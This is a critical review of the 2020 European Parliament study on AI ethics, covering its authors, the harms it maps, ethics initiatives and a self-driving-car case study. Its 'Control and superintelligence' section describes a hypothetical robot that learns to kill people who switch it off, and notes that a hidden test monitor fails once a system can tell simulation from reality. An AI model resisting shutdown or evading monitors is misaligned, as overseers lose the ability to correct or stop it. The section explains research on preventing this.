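# "The ethics of artificial intelligence: Issues and initiatives" (European Parliament STOA study, 2020)

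## What the study is and how it was made

*The ethics of artificial intelligence: Issues and initiatives* is a survey that Bird, Fox-Skelly and colleagues (2020) wrote for the European Parliament. Parliament published it in March 2020, together with a four-page options brief for legislators. About a third of the text describes the harms that artificial intelligence (AI) might do to people, institutions and the environment. Most of the rest reviews the principles, standards and national strategies that companies, professional bodies, campaign groups and governments had written in response. Near the end, Bird and colleagues compare two international frameworks with their list of harms to look for gaps.

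Eleanor Bird, Jasmin Fox-Skelly, Nicola Jenner, Ruth Larbey, Emma Weitkamp and Alan Winfield wrote the study at the Science Communication Unit of the University of the West of England (UWE) in Bristol. It reads like the work of science communicators, because it mostly explains and summarises and seldom argues a case of its own. Winfield brought the specialist background. The Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *Corrected oral evidence* (2017), a House of Lords transcript, lists him as Professor of Robot Ethics at the university. According to a case study for the REF, the United Kingdom's periodic assessment of university research, UWE's work on robot ethics grew out of a grant he held from 2006 to 2009, and has influenced industry standards and guided the British and European parliaments. Universities write these case studies to demonstrate their own influence, so such claims should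 be discounted somewhat.

### STOA and the commission

The European Parliament's Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA) commissioned the study. The initials come from an older name, Science and Technology Options Assessment. According to EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, Parliament launched STOA in March 1987 as an 18-month pilot and made it permanent the following year, on condition that it serve all standing committees. EPTA is a European network of technology assessment (TA) offices, which advise legislators on the likely effects of new technology. The Panel consists of Members of the European Parliament (MEPs), with 25 in October 2019 (Kuljanic and Millar, 2019) and 27 in 2024 (European Parliament, 2024).

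STOA's 2004 rules require it to give committees impartial studies of new technologies and to identify "the options for the best courses of action to take" (Times Higher Education, *New rules for Parliament's scientific and technological options assessment unit*). This is why the study came with policy options. A committee or a single MEP proposes a subject; the Panel may accept, change, merge or reject it; and the STOA secretariat then hires outside experts. The secretariat belongs to the Scientific Foresight Unit of the European Parliamentary Research Service, the Parliament's in-house research body. The service's *About EPRS* describes its mission as giving members and committees "independent, objective and authoritative analysis" of EU policy.

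STOA's own chair, Eva Kaili, a Greek member of the Socialists and Democrats group, proposed the study, according to *Mapping the AI ethics initiatives terrain* (2020) by Mihalis Kritikos, who managed the project for the Scientific Foresight Unit. The EPTA network's project entry, *The ethics of artificial intelligence* (2020), dates the work from January to March 2020. The research must have started earlier, because the study's reference list includes websites consulted as early as 11 March 2019. Parliamentary elections were held in May 2019, so one Panel presumably ordered the study and a largely new one received it. Kaili chaired both, according to Kuljanic and Millar.

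According to a disclaimer in the front matter, the authors are solely responsible for the content, and their opinions should not be taken as an official position of the Parliament. The document is background material for members and their staff. EPTA acknowledges in its entry on STOA that the effect of such material on lawmaking is hard to establish, because legislation seldom quotes the studies behind it and policy-makers draw on many sources at once. Three months later, STOA also published an in-house primer, *Artificial intelligence* (Boucher, 2020), which explains AI techniques and sets out responses to them, so the UWE study did not have to serve as the Parliament's general introduction to AI.

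### How the authors worked

The study has no methods chapter. Bird and colleagues give no search terms, databases or criteria for including initiatives, so a reader has to infer the procedure from the text and 22 pages of references. The references include academic papers, journalism, government strategies and the websites of the organisations under review. At least seven of the papers come from one issue of the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A*, including one by Winfield and a co-author. Much of the material on accidents and products relies on news stories from the *Guardian*, Reuters and the BBC. Quality control is uneven. For example, the link for one Finnish government report leads to a page of Google search results.

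The authors also interviewed John Havens, who spoke for the ethics initiative of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), and Jack Stilgoe, who works on science and technology policy at University College London. Their remarks appear mostly as short quotations at the head of a subsection. On inequality, for example, Stilgoe says "it's mostly an issue of politics – who benefits from AI?" The text then turns to the literature without analysing the remarks. Neither man was a detached check on the authors' views, because Havens represented one of the initiatives under review and Stilgoe had co-written a 2018 *Guardian* article with Winfield, which argued that self-driving car companies should not investigate their own crashes.

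Kritikos calls the part on initiatives a scoping review, which maps the range of writing on a subject rather than answering a narrow question. That describes the aim fairly, but scoping reviews normally include a search strategy, and without one nobody can test his statement that the study maps "the full spectrum" of standards, guidelines and strategies.

The study is good evidence of what people feared in 2019 and of which organisations had published which principles. It is much weaker evidence of how common or serious any harm is. A controlled experiment, an economic forecast and a newspaper report can appear together in it with no grading of their reliability. A published set of principles also does not show that its signatories follow it, and the study did not audit anyone's conduct.

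The plan changed during the project. UWE's *EU Parliament*, a project page written while the study was under way, describes a focus on "immediate issues faced by society" and two case studies, on healthcare and autonomous vehicles. The published version adds a third case study, on warfare, and also covers superintelligence and human extinction.

Bird and colleagues give May 2019 as the cut-off for the initiatives' publications and the national strategies. They added some later items, including a Council of Europe committee on AI that dates from September 2019. The last access date in the references is 12 November 2019, and nothing in the reference list dates from 2020. The updating was inconsistent. They open the chapter on strategies by saying that an American AI initiative "is expected soon", but a few pages later they describe the executive order that launched one in February 2019.

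### The policy moment

The study counts at least 22 sets of ethical principles for robotics and AI since January 2017, but cites no source for the figure. It attributes this rush of declarations to several causes: AI-driven applications had spread to most people's phones, the technology had reached sectors from policing to finance, and an AI "arms race" seemed possible. Within five years, AI ethics had moved from the universities into politics.

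For a study with this client, the most important of these texts was the EU's own. In April 2018 the European Commission published a Communication on Artificial Intelligence, its first strategy on the subject, and a coordinated plan with the member states followed in December. One objective of the plan was to develop ethics guidelines "with a global perspective". The Commission gave the job to an independent High-Level Expert Group, which issued a draft, consulted on it and published the final Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI in April 2019. The guidelines bind nobody. They set seven requirements for a trustworthy AI system, and an assessment list helps developers check their own work against them:

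1. Human agency and oversight. The guidelines discuss keeping a person in the decision loop and providing a stop button.
2. Technical robustness and safety, which includes resistance to attack and a fallback plan for failures.
3. Privacy and data governance, including rules on who may have access to data.
4. Transparency, so that people can find out how a system reached its decision.
5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness. Training data should represent different groups, to prevent biased outputs.
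6. Societal and environmental wellbeing. This covers energy and resource use along the supply chain, and also effects on social relationships and social skills.
7. Accountability, for which Bird and colleagues count more than ten conditions in the assessment list.

The study later uses the EU ethics guidelines as one of its two main benchmarks, alongside the principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

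Ursula von der Leyen had made AI a priority for her Commission and promised legislation on its "human and ethical implications", which eventually led to the AI Act of 2024. The study still calls her the "next" Commission President, although she had taken office in December 2019. It also does not cover the Commission's white paper on AI, which appeared on 19 February 2020 and set out options for regulation. Its account of the debate was therefore already slightly out of date when it was published in March.

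### Definitions and the narrow-AI premise

Bird and colleagues take their definition of AI from the Commission's 2018 communication. AI refers to systems that "display intelligent behaviour" by analysing their surroundings and acting, with some degree of autonomy, to reach specific goals. The definition covers pure software, such as search engines and voice assistants, and machines with AI inside them, such as drones and autonomous cars. Bird and colleagues call these machines intelligent robots and treat them as a subset of AI.

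The study defines intelligence as "doing the right thing at the right time" and adds three features from a 2007 survey of definitions by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. Intelligence is a property of an agent interacting with its environment, such as the home where a care robot works or the clinic where a diagnostic program is used. It has to do with the agent's success in reaching goals, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to new goals and surroundings. The study gives Hutter's name as "Hunt" and leaves the survey out of its references.

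"The ethics of artificial intelligence" attributes almost all of the ethical issues it surveys to interaction with humans. This fits deception by a companion robot or bias in a hiring tool. It fits less well with energy consumption and the poorly paid labelling of training data, which arise from making and running a system, whoever uses it. Both are among the gaps the study is best placed to point out, so its opening statement understates its findings.

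The study uses "machine learning" to mean AI that can learn or, in the case of robots, adapt to its environment. In supervised learning, developers train an artificial neural network, a web of simple connected units loosely modelled on brain cells, on a large number of inputs that people have already labelled, such as pictures marked "lion" or "giraffe". After training, the network should recognise a lion in a picture it has not seen before. If the examples do not represent the real task, the system will be biased. The network may also learn to detect a feature its designers did not intend. If every wolf in the training pictures stands in snow, the network may learn to detect snow, and then label a car in a snowy street as a wolf. Deep learning is the same method with many-layered networks and large data sets.

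The study's account of unsupervised learning is wrong by ordinary usage. Bird and colleagues say that it has no training data and that the system works out a task by trial and error, like a robot finding its way through a maze. That describes reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and adjusts to the rewards. In unsupervised learning, the system looks for patterns in unlabelled data. The error matters more now than in 2020, because language models get most of their ability from predicting the next piece of text in vast unlabelled collections, and neither of the study's two categories properly covers that.

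The authors define AI ethics as concerned with how the people who develop, make and operate AI should behave to minimise harm from bad design, inappropriate use or deliberate misuse. They place these duties on humans, and discuss machines that make their own moral choices in two pages of an appendix. They include present problems such as privacy and bias, effects on jobs in the near and medium term, and the distant possibility of systems that match or exceed human abilities.

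"The ethics of artificial intelligence" treats that last possibility as distant because it classes all existing AI as "narrow", meaning that a system can typically do only one specialised task, though it may do that task better than most people. Its examples are programs that play chess or Go, search engines and machine translation. Artificial general intelligence, comparable to human intelligence, is a long-term research goal, as is a care robot that could cook for an elderly person, wash up afterwards and help them into bed.

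The premise no longer describes the leading systems, because in 2026 a single general-purpose model can translate, draft a contract, write software and work through research mathematics. Companies also run such models as agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

The premise that every system has one job also shaped how the study is organised. Under that premise, it makes sense to examine ethical problems product by product, as the case studies on healthcare robots, cars and weapons do, and to ask what the designer intended. But the developer of a general-purpose model cannot list its uses in advance, and the company that deploys it may not be the one that trained it. Much of what the study says about bias, privacy or labour does not depend on the premise and still applies to general-purpose models, though its treatment of responsibility applies less easily.

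### The chapters

After the introduction, chapter 2 describes the harms in 32 pages, under six headings: society, human psychology, the financial system, the legal system, the environment and trust. Chapter 3, almost as long, describes the ethical initiatives, sorts their concerns into twelve categories and presents the three case studies. Chapter 4 discusses technical standards in five pages, and chapter 5 covers national and international strategies region by region. Chapter 6 compares the EU and OECD frameworks with the harms. This comparison is the most original part of the study but takes up less than three pages. Chapter 7 summarises the study and presents policy options in two pages, and the appendix on building ethical robots follows.

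## The harms the study maps and the evidence for them

Bird and colleagues give a reference for most of their claims in chapter 2, so readers can check them. Three of the best-known numbers in the chapter differ from the original sources, and the arguments are generally more reliable than the numbers.

### Society: jobs and hidden labour

The study's evidence on harms to society begins with employment. Bird and colleagues report a high probability that 47 percent of US workers will see their jobs automated over the next 20 years. The number comes from Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013), which made a weaker claim. Frey and Osborne estimated that 47 percent of US employment was in occupations at high risk, meaning that computers could potentially do the work after an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two". They also wrote that they did not try to estimate how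 many jobs employers would actually automate.

Frey and Osborne labelled 70 occupations by hand, then trained a statistical classifier on those labels and on nine measures of what a job requires, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. The classifier gave each of 702 occupations a probability of automation, and anything above 0.7 counted as high risk. When they trained it on half of the labels, it predicted the other half well, which shows that the labels were consistent but not that they were correct. The estimate also leaves out wages, regulation, public resistance, new kinds of jobs, and cases in which a machine takes over some of a worker's tasks and frees time for other tasks. Part of the ranking is also outdated. Frey and Osborne considered science fairly safe because it requires creativity, and used mathematicians as their example, but AI systems now prove research-level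 theorems.

Bird and colleagues also cite a 2014 survey of 1,896 experts, in which 48 percent expected robots and software to displace large numbers of workers and 52 percent expected technology to create at least as many jobs as it destroyed by 2025. This near-even split reflects the state of knowledge better than the 47 percent figure does. They are less careful about who would lose out. They suggest that women may suffer more because many work in caregiving, which robots are likely to affect. Yet a page earlier they list occupational therapists and health care social workers among the jobs with less than a one percent chance of automation, and add that preschool teaching also seems hard to automate.

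AI also creates jobs, and some of them are bad. People label the images used to train driverless cars, interpret queries that a chatbot can't handle, and view violent or abusive posts to decide whether a platform should delete them. Gray and Suri (2019), in *Ghost Work*, call this ghost work because companies often hide it from customers. In one of their examples, Uber's software flags a driver's account because he has shaved off his beard and no longer matches his photo on file. A worker in Hyderabad has a few seconds to compare the two pictures. Neither the driver nor the passenger knows she exists. If her answer fails an automatic check, she earns nothing and has no real way to complain. Another worker, in Houston, earns about $40 in a ten-hour day.

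Bird and colleagues cite Gray and Suri's book for an estimate that 20 million people worldwide do ghost work. But Gray and Suri wrote that roughly 20 million adults in the United States had earned money from on-demand tasks in the previous year, a figure they took from a 2016 Pew Research Center report. Pew's survey covered digital gig platforms of all kinds, including ride-hailing, so it is weak evidence of how many people label data. The mistake may have come from a Kirkus review, reproduced on the book's website, which also gives the figure as "20 million individuals worldwide". Gray and Suri warn that no other tally corroborates the number, and they cite estimates for the US gig economy as low as 1.25 million. The case for taking ghost work seriously rests on their interviews and fieldwork, which don't depend on the total.

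The other social harms the chapter describes include surveillance, bias, loss of privacy and the manipulation of elections. The privacy argument is one of the better ones. Machine learning can turn harmless data into sensitive data, for example by predicting a person's political preferences from their social media use. EU data protection law covers personal data, but not the anonymous aggregates on which developers usually train models. Bird and colleagues point out that an attacker can sometimes reconstruct personal data from the finished model, and that the people in the training data have few rights over that model. They are too confident about elections, because neither of the figures they cite measures how many votes changed. They report that bots produced a quarter of Twitter traffic about the 2016 US election, and that Cambridge Analytica obtained data on more than 50 million Facebook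 users.

### Psychology: cooperation and companionship

People may treat each other differently after dealing with machines. The main evidence comes from *How AI Will Rewire Us*, a magazine article by Christakis (2019) about experiments in his laboratory at Yale. Several thousand people played an online game over many rounds. In each round they could keep their money or give some to their neighbours, and the researchers doubled whatever they gave. About two-thirds of the players were generous at first. The researchers then added a few bots that posed as people and always kept their money, and eventually the human players stopped cooperating altogether.

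Christakis does not say how many bots there were or what happened in groups without them. This matters because cooperation in such games tends to decline anyway. *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020) reports a later experiment with a similar game, in which the share of players who cooperated in groups without bots fell from 65.1 to 36.4 percent over 30 rounds. Selfish bots may well speed up the collapse, but the magazine account does not show how much of it they caused.

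The same experiment also showed that bots can help. When Shirado and Christakis programmed bots to offer players a chance to cut ties with people who had not cooperated, cooperation rose from 60.4 to 79.4 percent. When bots introduced players to cooperators, cooperation fell from 69.9 to 31.7 percent, apparently because selfish players could attach themselves to generous ones. Bots that always cooperated made little difference. All the bots followed simple fixed rules, so the results are more about how a group reacts to certain behaviour than about AI specifically. Bird and colleagues published their study six months before this paper appeared, but they do describe two earlier experiments in which clumsy robots or bots improved human teamwork.

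The study's discussion of companion robots relies on philosophy rather than experiments. It cites Robert Sparrow, who argued in 2002 that people benefit from a robot's companionship only if they delude themselves about what it is. He concluded that such a relationship is wrong even when it makes them happy, because people have a duty to see the world accurately. His premise that the benefit requires a delusion is weak. Christakis mentions the journalist Judith Shulevitz, who tells Google Assistant things she would not tell her husband, presumably without mistaking it for a person. Sparrow's argument is stronger for small children and people with dementia, who may not be able to keep in mind that a robot is not a person.

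A more practical danger is that someone else exploits the attachment. Bird and colleagues describe a hacker who takes over a personal robot and uses its owner's trust to sell products. A manufacturer could do the same without hacking the robot. Bird and colleagues also worry that a companion that never leaves or argues could make people impatient with human relationships. They imagined these companions mainly as robots, but the ones now in wide use are chatbots, which cost far less.

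### Finance: speed and tacit collusion

Trading algorithms act too fast for people to supervise each decision. On 1 August 2012, an automated trading agent at the American firm Knight Capital was processing 212 small customer orders when it mistakenly began sending millions of orders to the stock market. In 45 minutes it carried out more than four million transactions. The firm lost $460 million, and its shares fell by almost 75 percent. Bird and colleagues class this as an accident, and nothing in their account suggests that the agent had learned a bad strategy. An ordinary fault caused such large losses because the software could repeat it so quickly. The case is therefore better evidence for automatic trading limits than for fears about machine learning.

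Pricing algorithms may keep prices high even if no one designed them to collude. Suppose two shops each sell 50 units a day at €10, and each unit costs them €6, so each shop makes €200 a day. If one shop cuts its price to €9 and the other takes a day to notice, the cheaper shop may win all 100 customers and make €300. If the other shop's algorithm matches the cut at once, both still sell 50 units and each makes only €150. An algorithm that maximises profit will therefore leave the price at €10. The shops have not agreed to keep the price high, so a competition authority may have no agreement to find.

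Bird and colleagues take this reasoning from the competition lawyers Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke. They cite no market in which this had happened. The reasoning is also weaker if there are many sellers or if customers are slow to notice price changes. For market manipulation, they cite simulations in which trading agents learned by trial and error to spoof, which means placing orders without intending to execute them. The law usually defines manipulation by intent, and it is unclear whether an algorithm can have any.

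### Law: guilt, liability and the responsibility gap

A crime normally requires both a voluntary act or omission (*actus reus*) and a guilty mind (*mens rea*), such as an intention to commit the offence or knowledge that it will happen. AI can separate the two. If a program chooses a company's investments so badly that the company goes bankrupt, the result may look like fraud even though no person intended it. Bird and colleagues also note that this creates a perverse incentive, because developers can more easily deny a guilty mind the less they know about what their system is doing.

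The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy proposed three models of criminal liability for such cases in 2010:

- Perpetrator via another. The law treats the AI as an innocent agent, like a child whom an adult sends to steal. The programmer or user who gave the instruction is guilty.
- Natural probable consequence. Someone builds a system for a good purpose, and it commits an offence anyway. For example, a factory robot might injure a worker whom it wrongly classes as a threat to its task. Its programmers may be liable as accomplices if they knew that such an offence was a natural or probable result of their design.
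- Direct liability. The AI itself is guilty. This is easiest to imagine for offences such as speeding, which require no intent. For anything else, a court would have to find a guilty mind in a program and then decide how to punish it.

Some cases fit none of the three models, because nobody ordered the harm, nobody could foresee it, and the program has no mind. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a responsibility gap in 2004. He argued that people are responsible only for what they can predict and control. A learning system changes after its release as it interacts with its surroundings, so its manufacturer and operator may be unable, even in principle, to predict what it will do, and it would then be unfair to blame them.

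Even if developers cannot predict a system's behaviour, others can fairly blame them for knowingly releasing an unpredictable system, especially if they could foresee the general kind of harm. Bird and colleagues quote the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who would hold the owner or operator responsible, or the manufacturer if the machine malfunctions, as with any other product. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the Commission to explore giving the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons", which would make the robots themselves responsible for damage they cause. Several AI and robotics experts objected in an open letter that this would misplace responsibility.

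Civil claims for compensation do not usually require intent. After an ordinary car crash, a victim claiming negligence must show that the driver breached a duty of care and that the breach caused actual damage. Insurers settle most such cases cheaply. If software was driving, the victim may instead have to bring a product liability claim against the manufacturer and show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. That requires expert witnesses who can analyse algorithms and sensor data. Victims could therefore find it harder to get compensation even if the cars crash less often. Bird and colleagues explain this well, but the design test they describe comes from American law, so it is less useful to a European legislature.

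### Environment: a reversed ratio

The main environmental harms in the chapter are mining for battery metals, electronic waste and electricity use. Bird and colleagues state that developing one language-processing model has a carbon footprint more than seven times that of an average human in a year, and roughly 1.5 times that of a car over its lifetime, including fuel. They cite *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019). The human comparison is right, but they have the car comparison backwards. The paper estimates 78,468 pounds of carbon dioxide for the model and 126,000 pounds for the car, so the car emits about 1.6 times as much as the model.

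The 78,468 pounds cover six months of research, in which the developers ran 4,789 training jobs. A single training run of the finished model produced only about 39 pounds. Strubell and colleagues calculated the emissions from the power draw of the processors, an average allowance for cooling and other overheads, and the average American electricity mix.

Strubell and colleagues also made a much larger estimate, of 626,155 pounds, for a project in which software searched automatically for a better model design. The popular comparison with the lifetime emissions of five cars, which *Counting Carbon* (2023) repeats, comes from this estimate. The estimate was far too high because it assumed full-size training runs, while the search had tested designs on a small substitute task, as *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) explained. This error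 made the energy estimate 18.7 times too high for an average organisation. The search took place in an efficient Google data centre, where emissions were 88 times lower than the estimate. Most of Patterson's team worked at Google, which had an interest in a low number but also had the measurements. The correction does not affect the figure that Bird and colleagues used.

Larger models soon exceeded the old estimates. Patterson and colleagues put the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, at 1,287 megawatt-hours and 552 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, or nearly ten car lifetimes by Strubell's measure. They also cite an estimate by the chipmaker Nvidia that 80 to 90 percent of the machine-learning workload comes from running models after training, so training is the smaller part of the total. In 2021, before the data-centre building boom of the mid-2020s, they were still optimistic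 because data centres' energy use worldwide had grown by only 6 percent since 2010, while their computing capacity had grown by 550 percent.

Bird and colleagues set possible savings against these harms. For example, self-driving cars programmed to drive economically might use up to 20 percent less fuel. This projection is for each journey, so total emissions might not fall if cheaper, easier travel led people to drive more.

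### Trust: what counts as fair

Under the heading of trust, Bird and colleagues discuss whether AI systems are fair, transparent and accountable. Their main example on fairness is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to assess how likely a defendant was to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that it more often wrongly predicted reoffending for black defendants, and more often wrongly predicted the opposite for white ones. Bird and colleagues call the program strongly biased. Later they list four definitions of fairness, but they never say which one their verdict uses:

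- Statistical parity: courts detain the same proportion of each racial group.
- Conditional statistical parity: they detain the same proportion of each group among people with the same legitimate risk factors, such as the number of prior convictions.
- Predictive equality: among people who would not have reoffended, they detain the same proportion of each group. In other words, the false positive rates are equal.
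- Calibration: among people with the same risk score, the same proportion of each group reoffends.

ProPublica's complaint about black defendants concerns predictive equality. A program can fail that test and still be perfectly calibrated. Suppose a score labels people in two groups of 100 as high or low risk, and in both groups 60 percent of those labeled high risk and 10 percent of those labeled low risk reoffend. The court detains everyone labeled high risk and releases everyone else.

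| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, detained | 80 | 20 |
| Detained who would not have reoffended | 32 | 8 |
| Low risk, released | 20 | 80 |
| Released who do not reoffend | 18 | 72 |
| All who would not reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 32/50 = 64% | 8/80 = 10% |

The score means the same thing in both groups, yet a harmless person in group A is more than six times as likely to go to jail as one in group B. To reduce the share of harmless people jailed in A to 10 percent, the court could detain only 12 or 13 of A's 80 high-risk people, while still detaining all 20 in B. People with the same score would then be treated differently, and about 40 of those released would reoffend. The conflict arises because half of group A reoffends but only a fifth of group B does. Better programming cannot remove it as long as that difference remains and the predictions are imperfect,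 so someone has to decide which kind of unfairness is worse.

The example also casts doubt on how Bird and colleagues explain the bias in COMPAS. They write that the program did not receive defendants' race but inferred it from other information, such as address. This can happen, but false positive rates can differ without it. They do in the example, even though the score contains no information about group membership beyond the risk itself.

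Transparency would at least let people see which choice a system's designers had made. In Houston, a program rated teachers by their students' test scores, and those with low ratings could lose their jobs. The company that made the program considered the algorithm a trade secret and refused to disclose how it worked. The teachers sued, and a federal judge ruled that the program had violated their civil rights. Even without such secrecy, the designers of a neural network may be unable to explain its results. Bird and colleagues describe one way around this, which is to work out what would have changed the decision. A bank could tell an applicant that it refused a mortgage on an income of £30,000 but would have approved it at £45,000. The applicant can then challenge the decision without seeing the code, though this explanation does not show whether the rule itself is fair.

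### Control and superintelligence

Bird and colleagues also treat control as a matter of trust. They describe the fear that a superintelligence, an AI that surpasses human abilities, might take over resources and drive humanity to extinction. They write that "most researchers agree this threat is unlikely to occur", but cite no survey or researcher. That claim would need a source in 2026, because leading AI researchers now disagree openly about how likely a takeover is, and some consider the risk high.

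The study's own example, Bryson's chess-playing robot, suggests that the problem does not depend on superintelligence. Because being switched off at night keeps it from improving its game, the robot learns to shoot the people who switch it off. To do this, it needs only a goal, some means of acting in the world, and a way to learn that staying on helps. It does not need general intelligence or hatred of humans.

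Researchers had already proposed several remedies. In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong modified certain kinds of reinforcement learning to make systems "safely interruptible", meaning that they do not learn to avoid or prevent interruptions by their operators. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested keeping a system uncertain about its true goal, so that it has no reason to disable its off switch. Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz objected that operators press an emergency button only after something has gone wrong, which is too late. They preferred to test a system continually in simulated worlds, using a monitor hidden from the system. Bird and colleagues report this disagreement fairly. But a hidden monitor works only as long as the system cannot tell a simulation from the real world, and that becomes harder to guarantee as systems become more capable.

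## The initiatives, standards and national strategies it compares

Chapter 3 covers organisations that want to prevent the harms discussed earlier. Bird and colleagues list 22 initiatives in a table, with the location, main concerns, publications and funders of each. Nine are American, and only the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence is from outside Europe and North America. The initiatives vary widely in type and include a Finnish company that offers software for checking AI systems, a British government advisory centre, a global trade union federation and a European robotics network that the Commission funded from 2000 to 2004.

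The table's most interesting column covers funding, but the discussion that follows does not use it. Facebook gave $7.5 million over five years to start the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence in Germany. Google funds AI4All, which tries to bring under-represented groups into the field. Researchers from Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft formed the Partnership on AI. The funding entry for seven of the 22 initiatives is "unknown". Organisations with industry funding can still call for limits on AI. The AI Now Institute, which Google and Microsoft Research help to fund, urged public agencies to ban AI systems whose decisions nobody can explain. Still, a legislator would want to know which advice comes from the companies that a law would regulate.

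### Twelve kinds of concern

Four of the initiatives differ enough to show the range of approaches. The IEEE published the first edition of *Ethically Aligned Design* in March 2019, after drafts that *IEEE 7010* (2020) dates to 2016 and 2017. It is a long document for engineers and policymakers, based on universal human values, people's control over their own data, and technical dependability. The 23 Asilomar principles come from the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation whose top donors include Elon Musk. They address a more distant future, with systems much more capable than people. The institute worries more about the competence of such systems than about malice, and compares humanity to ants whose hill is in the way of a hydroelectric scheme.

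The Montréal Declaration came from a process with 400 participants from across society, and its values include democracy and knowledge. UNI Global Union is mainly concerned with workers, but also wants a ban on attributing legal responsibility to robots.

Bird and colleagues sort the concerns of all 22 into twelve categories:

| Category | One demand under this heading |
|---|---|
| Human rights and well-being | Montréal Declaration: AI should help people fulfil their potential |
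| Emotional harm | IEEE: people should opt in before a system nudges their behaviour |
| Accountability and responsibility | IEEE: registers should show who is legally responsible for a system |
| Security, privacy, accessibility and transparency | Asilomar: people must be able to find out why a system failed |
| Safety and trust | IEEE: institutions should set up boards to review AI projects |
| Social harm and social justice | AI4All and AI Now: under-represented groups should take part at every stage |
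| Financial harm | UNI Global Union: unions and employers should sit on AI governance bodies |
| Lawfulness and justice | IEEE: the law should not treat an AI as a person |
| Control and misuse | IEEE: devices that collect personal data should carry a warning |
| Environmental harm | UNI Global Union: AI should protect biodiversity and ecosystems |
| Informed use | IEEE: employers should assess the impact before they collect staff data |
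| Existential risk | Asilomar: nobody should assume a firm upper limit on future AI |

According to Bird and colleagues, all the initiatives hold that AI must not infringe human rights, all treat transparency and accountability as important, and the vast majority call for systems that outsiders can audit. Principles this general are easy to agree on. The categories also overlap, since transparency appears under accountability, privacy and law. The IEEE contributes proposals to all twelve categories, often the only detailed ones, so the comparison is largely a summary of *Ethically Aligned Design* with notes on which other organisations support its proposals.

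In June 2019, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena published a more systematic count, *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines*, which found 84 documents containing ethical principles for AI. Only ten of the 22 initiatives have a document on that list. Part of the gap arises because some organisations in the table had published no principles, and chapter 5 of the study covers several of the government texts. The serious omission is the companies' own rules. Private companies issued 19 of the 84 documents, more than any other type of body, but the table has no row for Google, Microsoft, IBM, SAP or OpenAI, which each wrote one.

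Agreement is also weaker in the larger sample, where Jobin and colleagues found no principle common to all 84 documents. Transparency came closest, with 73, followed by justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence and responsibility (60 each) and privacy (47). Sustainability appeared in 14, dignity in 13 and solidarity in six. Leaving out a principle does not imply disagreement with it, but documents often used the same word in different senses. On transparency, some called for companies to disclose source code, others their data use or the limits of their systems. *From What to How* (2019), which compares the EU and OECD texts with the Beijing AI Principles and two others, calls the consensus fragile for the same reason.

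### Self-driving cars and the ethical black box

Of the study's three case studies, the one on autonomous vehicles is the best because it traces a vague demand, accountability, to a missing piece of equipment. It starts from the automation scale of the standards body SAE International, which runs from 0 (no automation) to 5 (no human needed). At level 2, which includes Tesla's Autopilot, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at once. At level 3, the car handles anything urgent, so drivers may look away and need only take over when the car alerts them.

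Bird and colleagues describe four deaths:

- January 2016, Hebei, China. Gao Yaning's Tesla hit the back of a road-sweeping truck. His family believe that Autopilot was on. Tesla said the damage made it impossible to tell.
- May 2016, Florida. Joshua Brown's Tesla collided with a truck while Autopilot was on. One federal investigation put the fault on Brown, and a later one blamed both Autopilot and his over-reliance on it.
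- March 2018, California. Wei Huang's Tesla ran into a highway safety barrier, which Bird and colleagues put down to a navigation mistake by Autopilot.
- March 2018, Arizona. A test car belonging to Uber hit Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a street at night. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with an autonomous car. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable.

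Bird and colleagues make some slips in this account. They date the Arizona crash to March in chapter 2 but to May in the case study. They credit both Florida findings to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, under two versions of its name, though the second finding came from the National Transportation Safety Board. They also class the Uber car as level 3, yet report that Uber relied on the driver for emergency braking, which their own table puts at level 2. The level matters because it determines whether the driver was supposed to be watching.

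Nobody had yet agreed on standards or procedures for investigating such crashes. The cars' data recorders were proprietary, so investigators depended for critical evidence on the manufacturer, which might itself be at fault. Tesla did not let customers see their own logs, but the *Guardian* found several cases in which the company had given drivers' data to the press, without the drivers' permission, to show that its technology was not to blame.

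The proposed remedy is an ethical black box, a standard recorder that independent investigators can read, as they do after an air accident. In the Hebei case, a recorder that survived the crash could have settled whether Autopilot was on. It would have helped less in Florida, where investigators already knew this and the argument was about how to divide the blame. According to Winfield and Studley (2023), in *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI*, a draft open standard now exists for black boxes in social robots. Winfield is the standard's first author and so has a stake in the idea. A recorder in a private home would also have no official reader because, according to the same paper, no agency has the job of investigating robot accidents there.

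Near misses are also useful evidence, and aviation authorities log them thoroughly. For cars, Bird and colleagues found only one partial equivalent. California requires companies that test autonomous cars on public roads to report disengagements, the times when the human driver had to take control for safety reasons. In 2018 Waymo reported one disengagement for every 11,017 miles and Apple one for every 1.15 miles.

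The disengagement figures do not show that Waymo's cars were almost 10,000 times safer. Critics told the state that its loose wording let companies leave events out. Companies may also test on easier or harder roads, and one that tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt will report more disengagements than one that tells them to wait. If the public treats the number as a score, companies have a reason to tell drivers to wait, which is more dangerous.

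Bird and colleagues are less cautious elsewhere in the case study. They give no reference for their claim that statistics show people are "almost certainly safer" in a car driven by a computer, and shortly afterwards they explain that policymakers lack the data on accidents and near misses.

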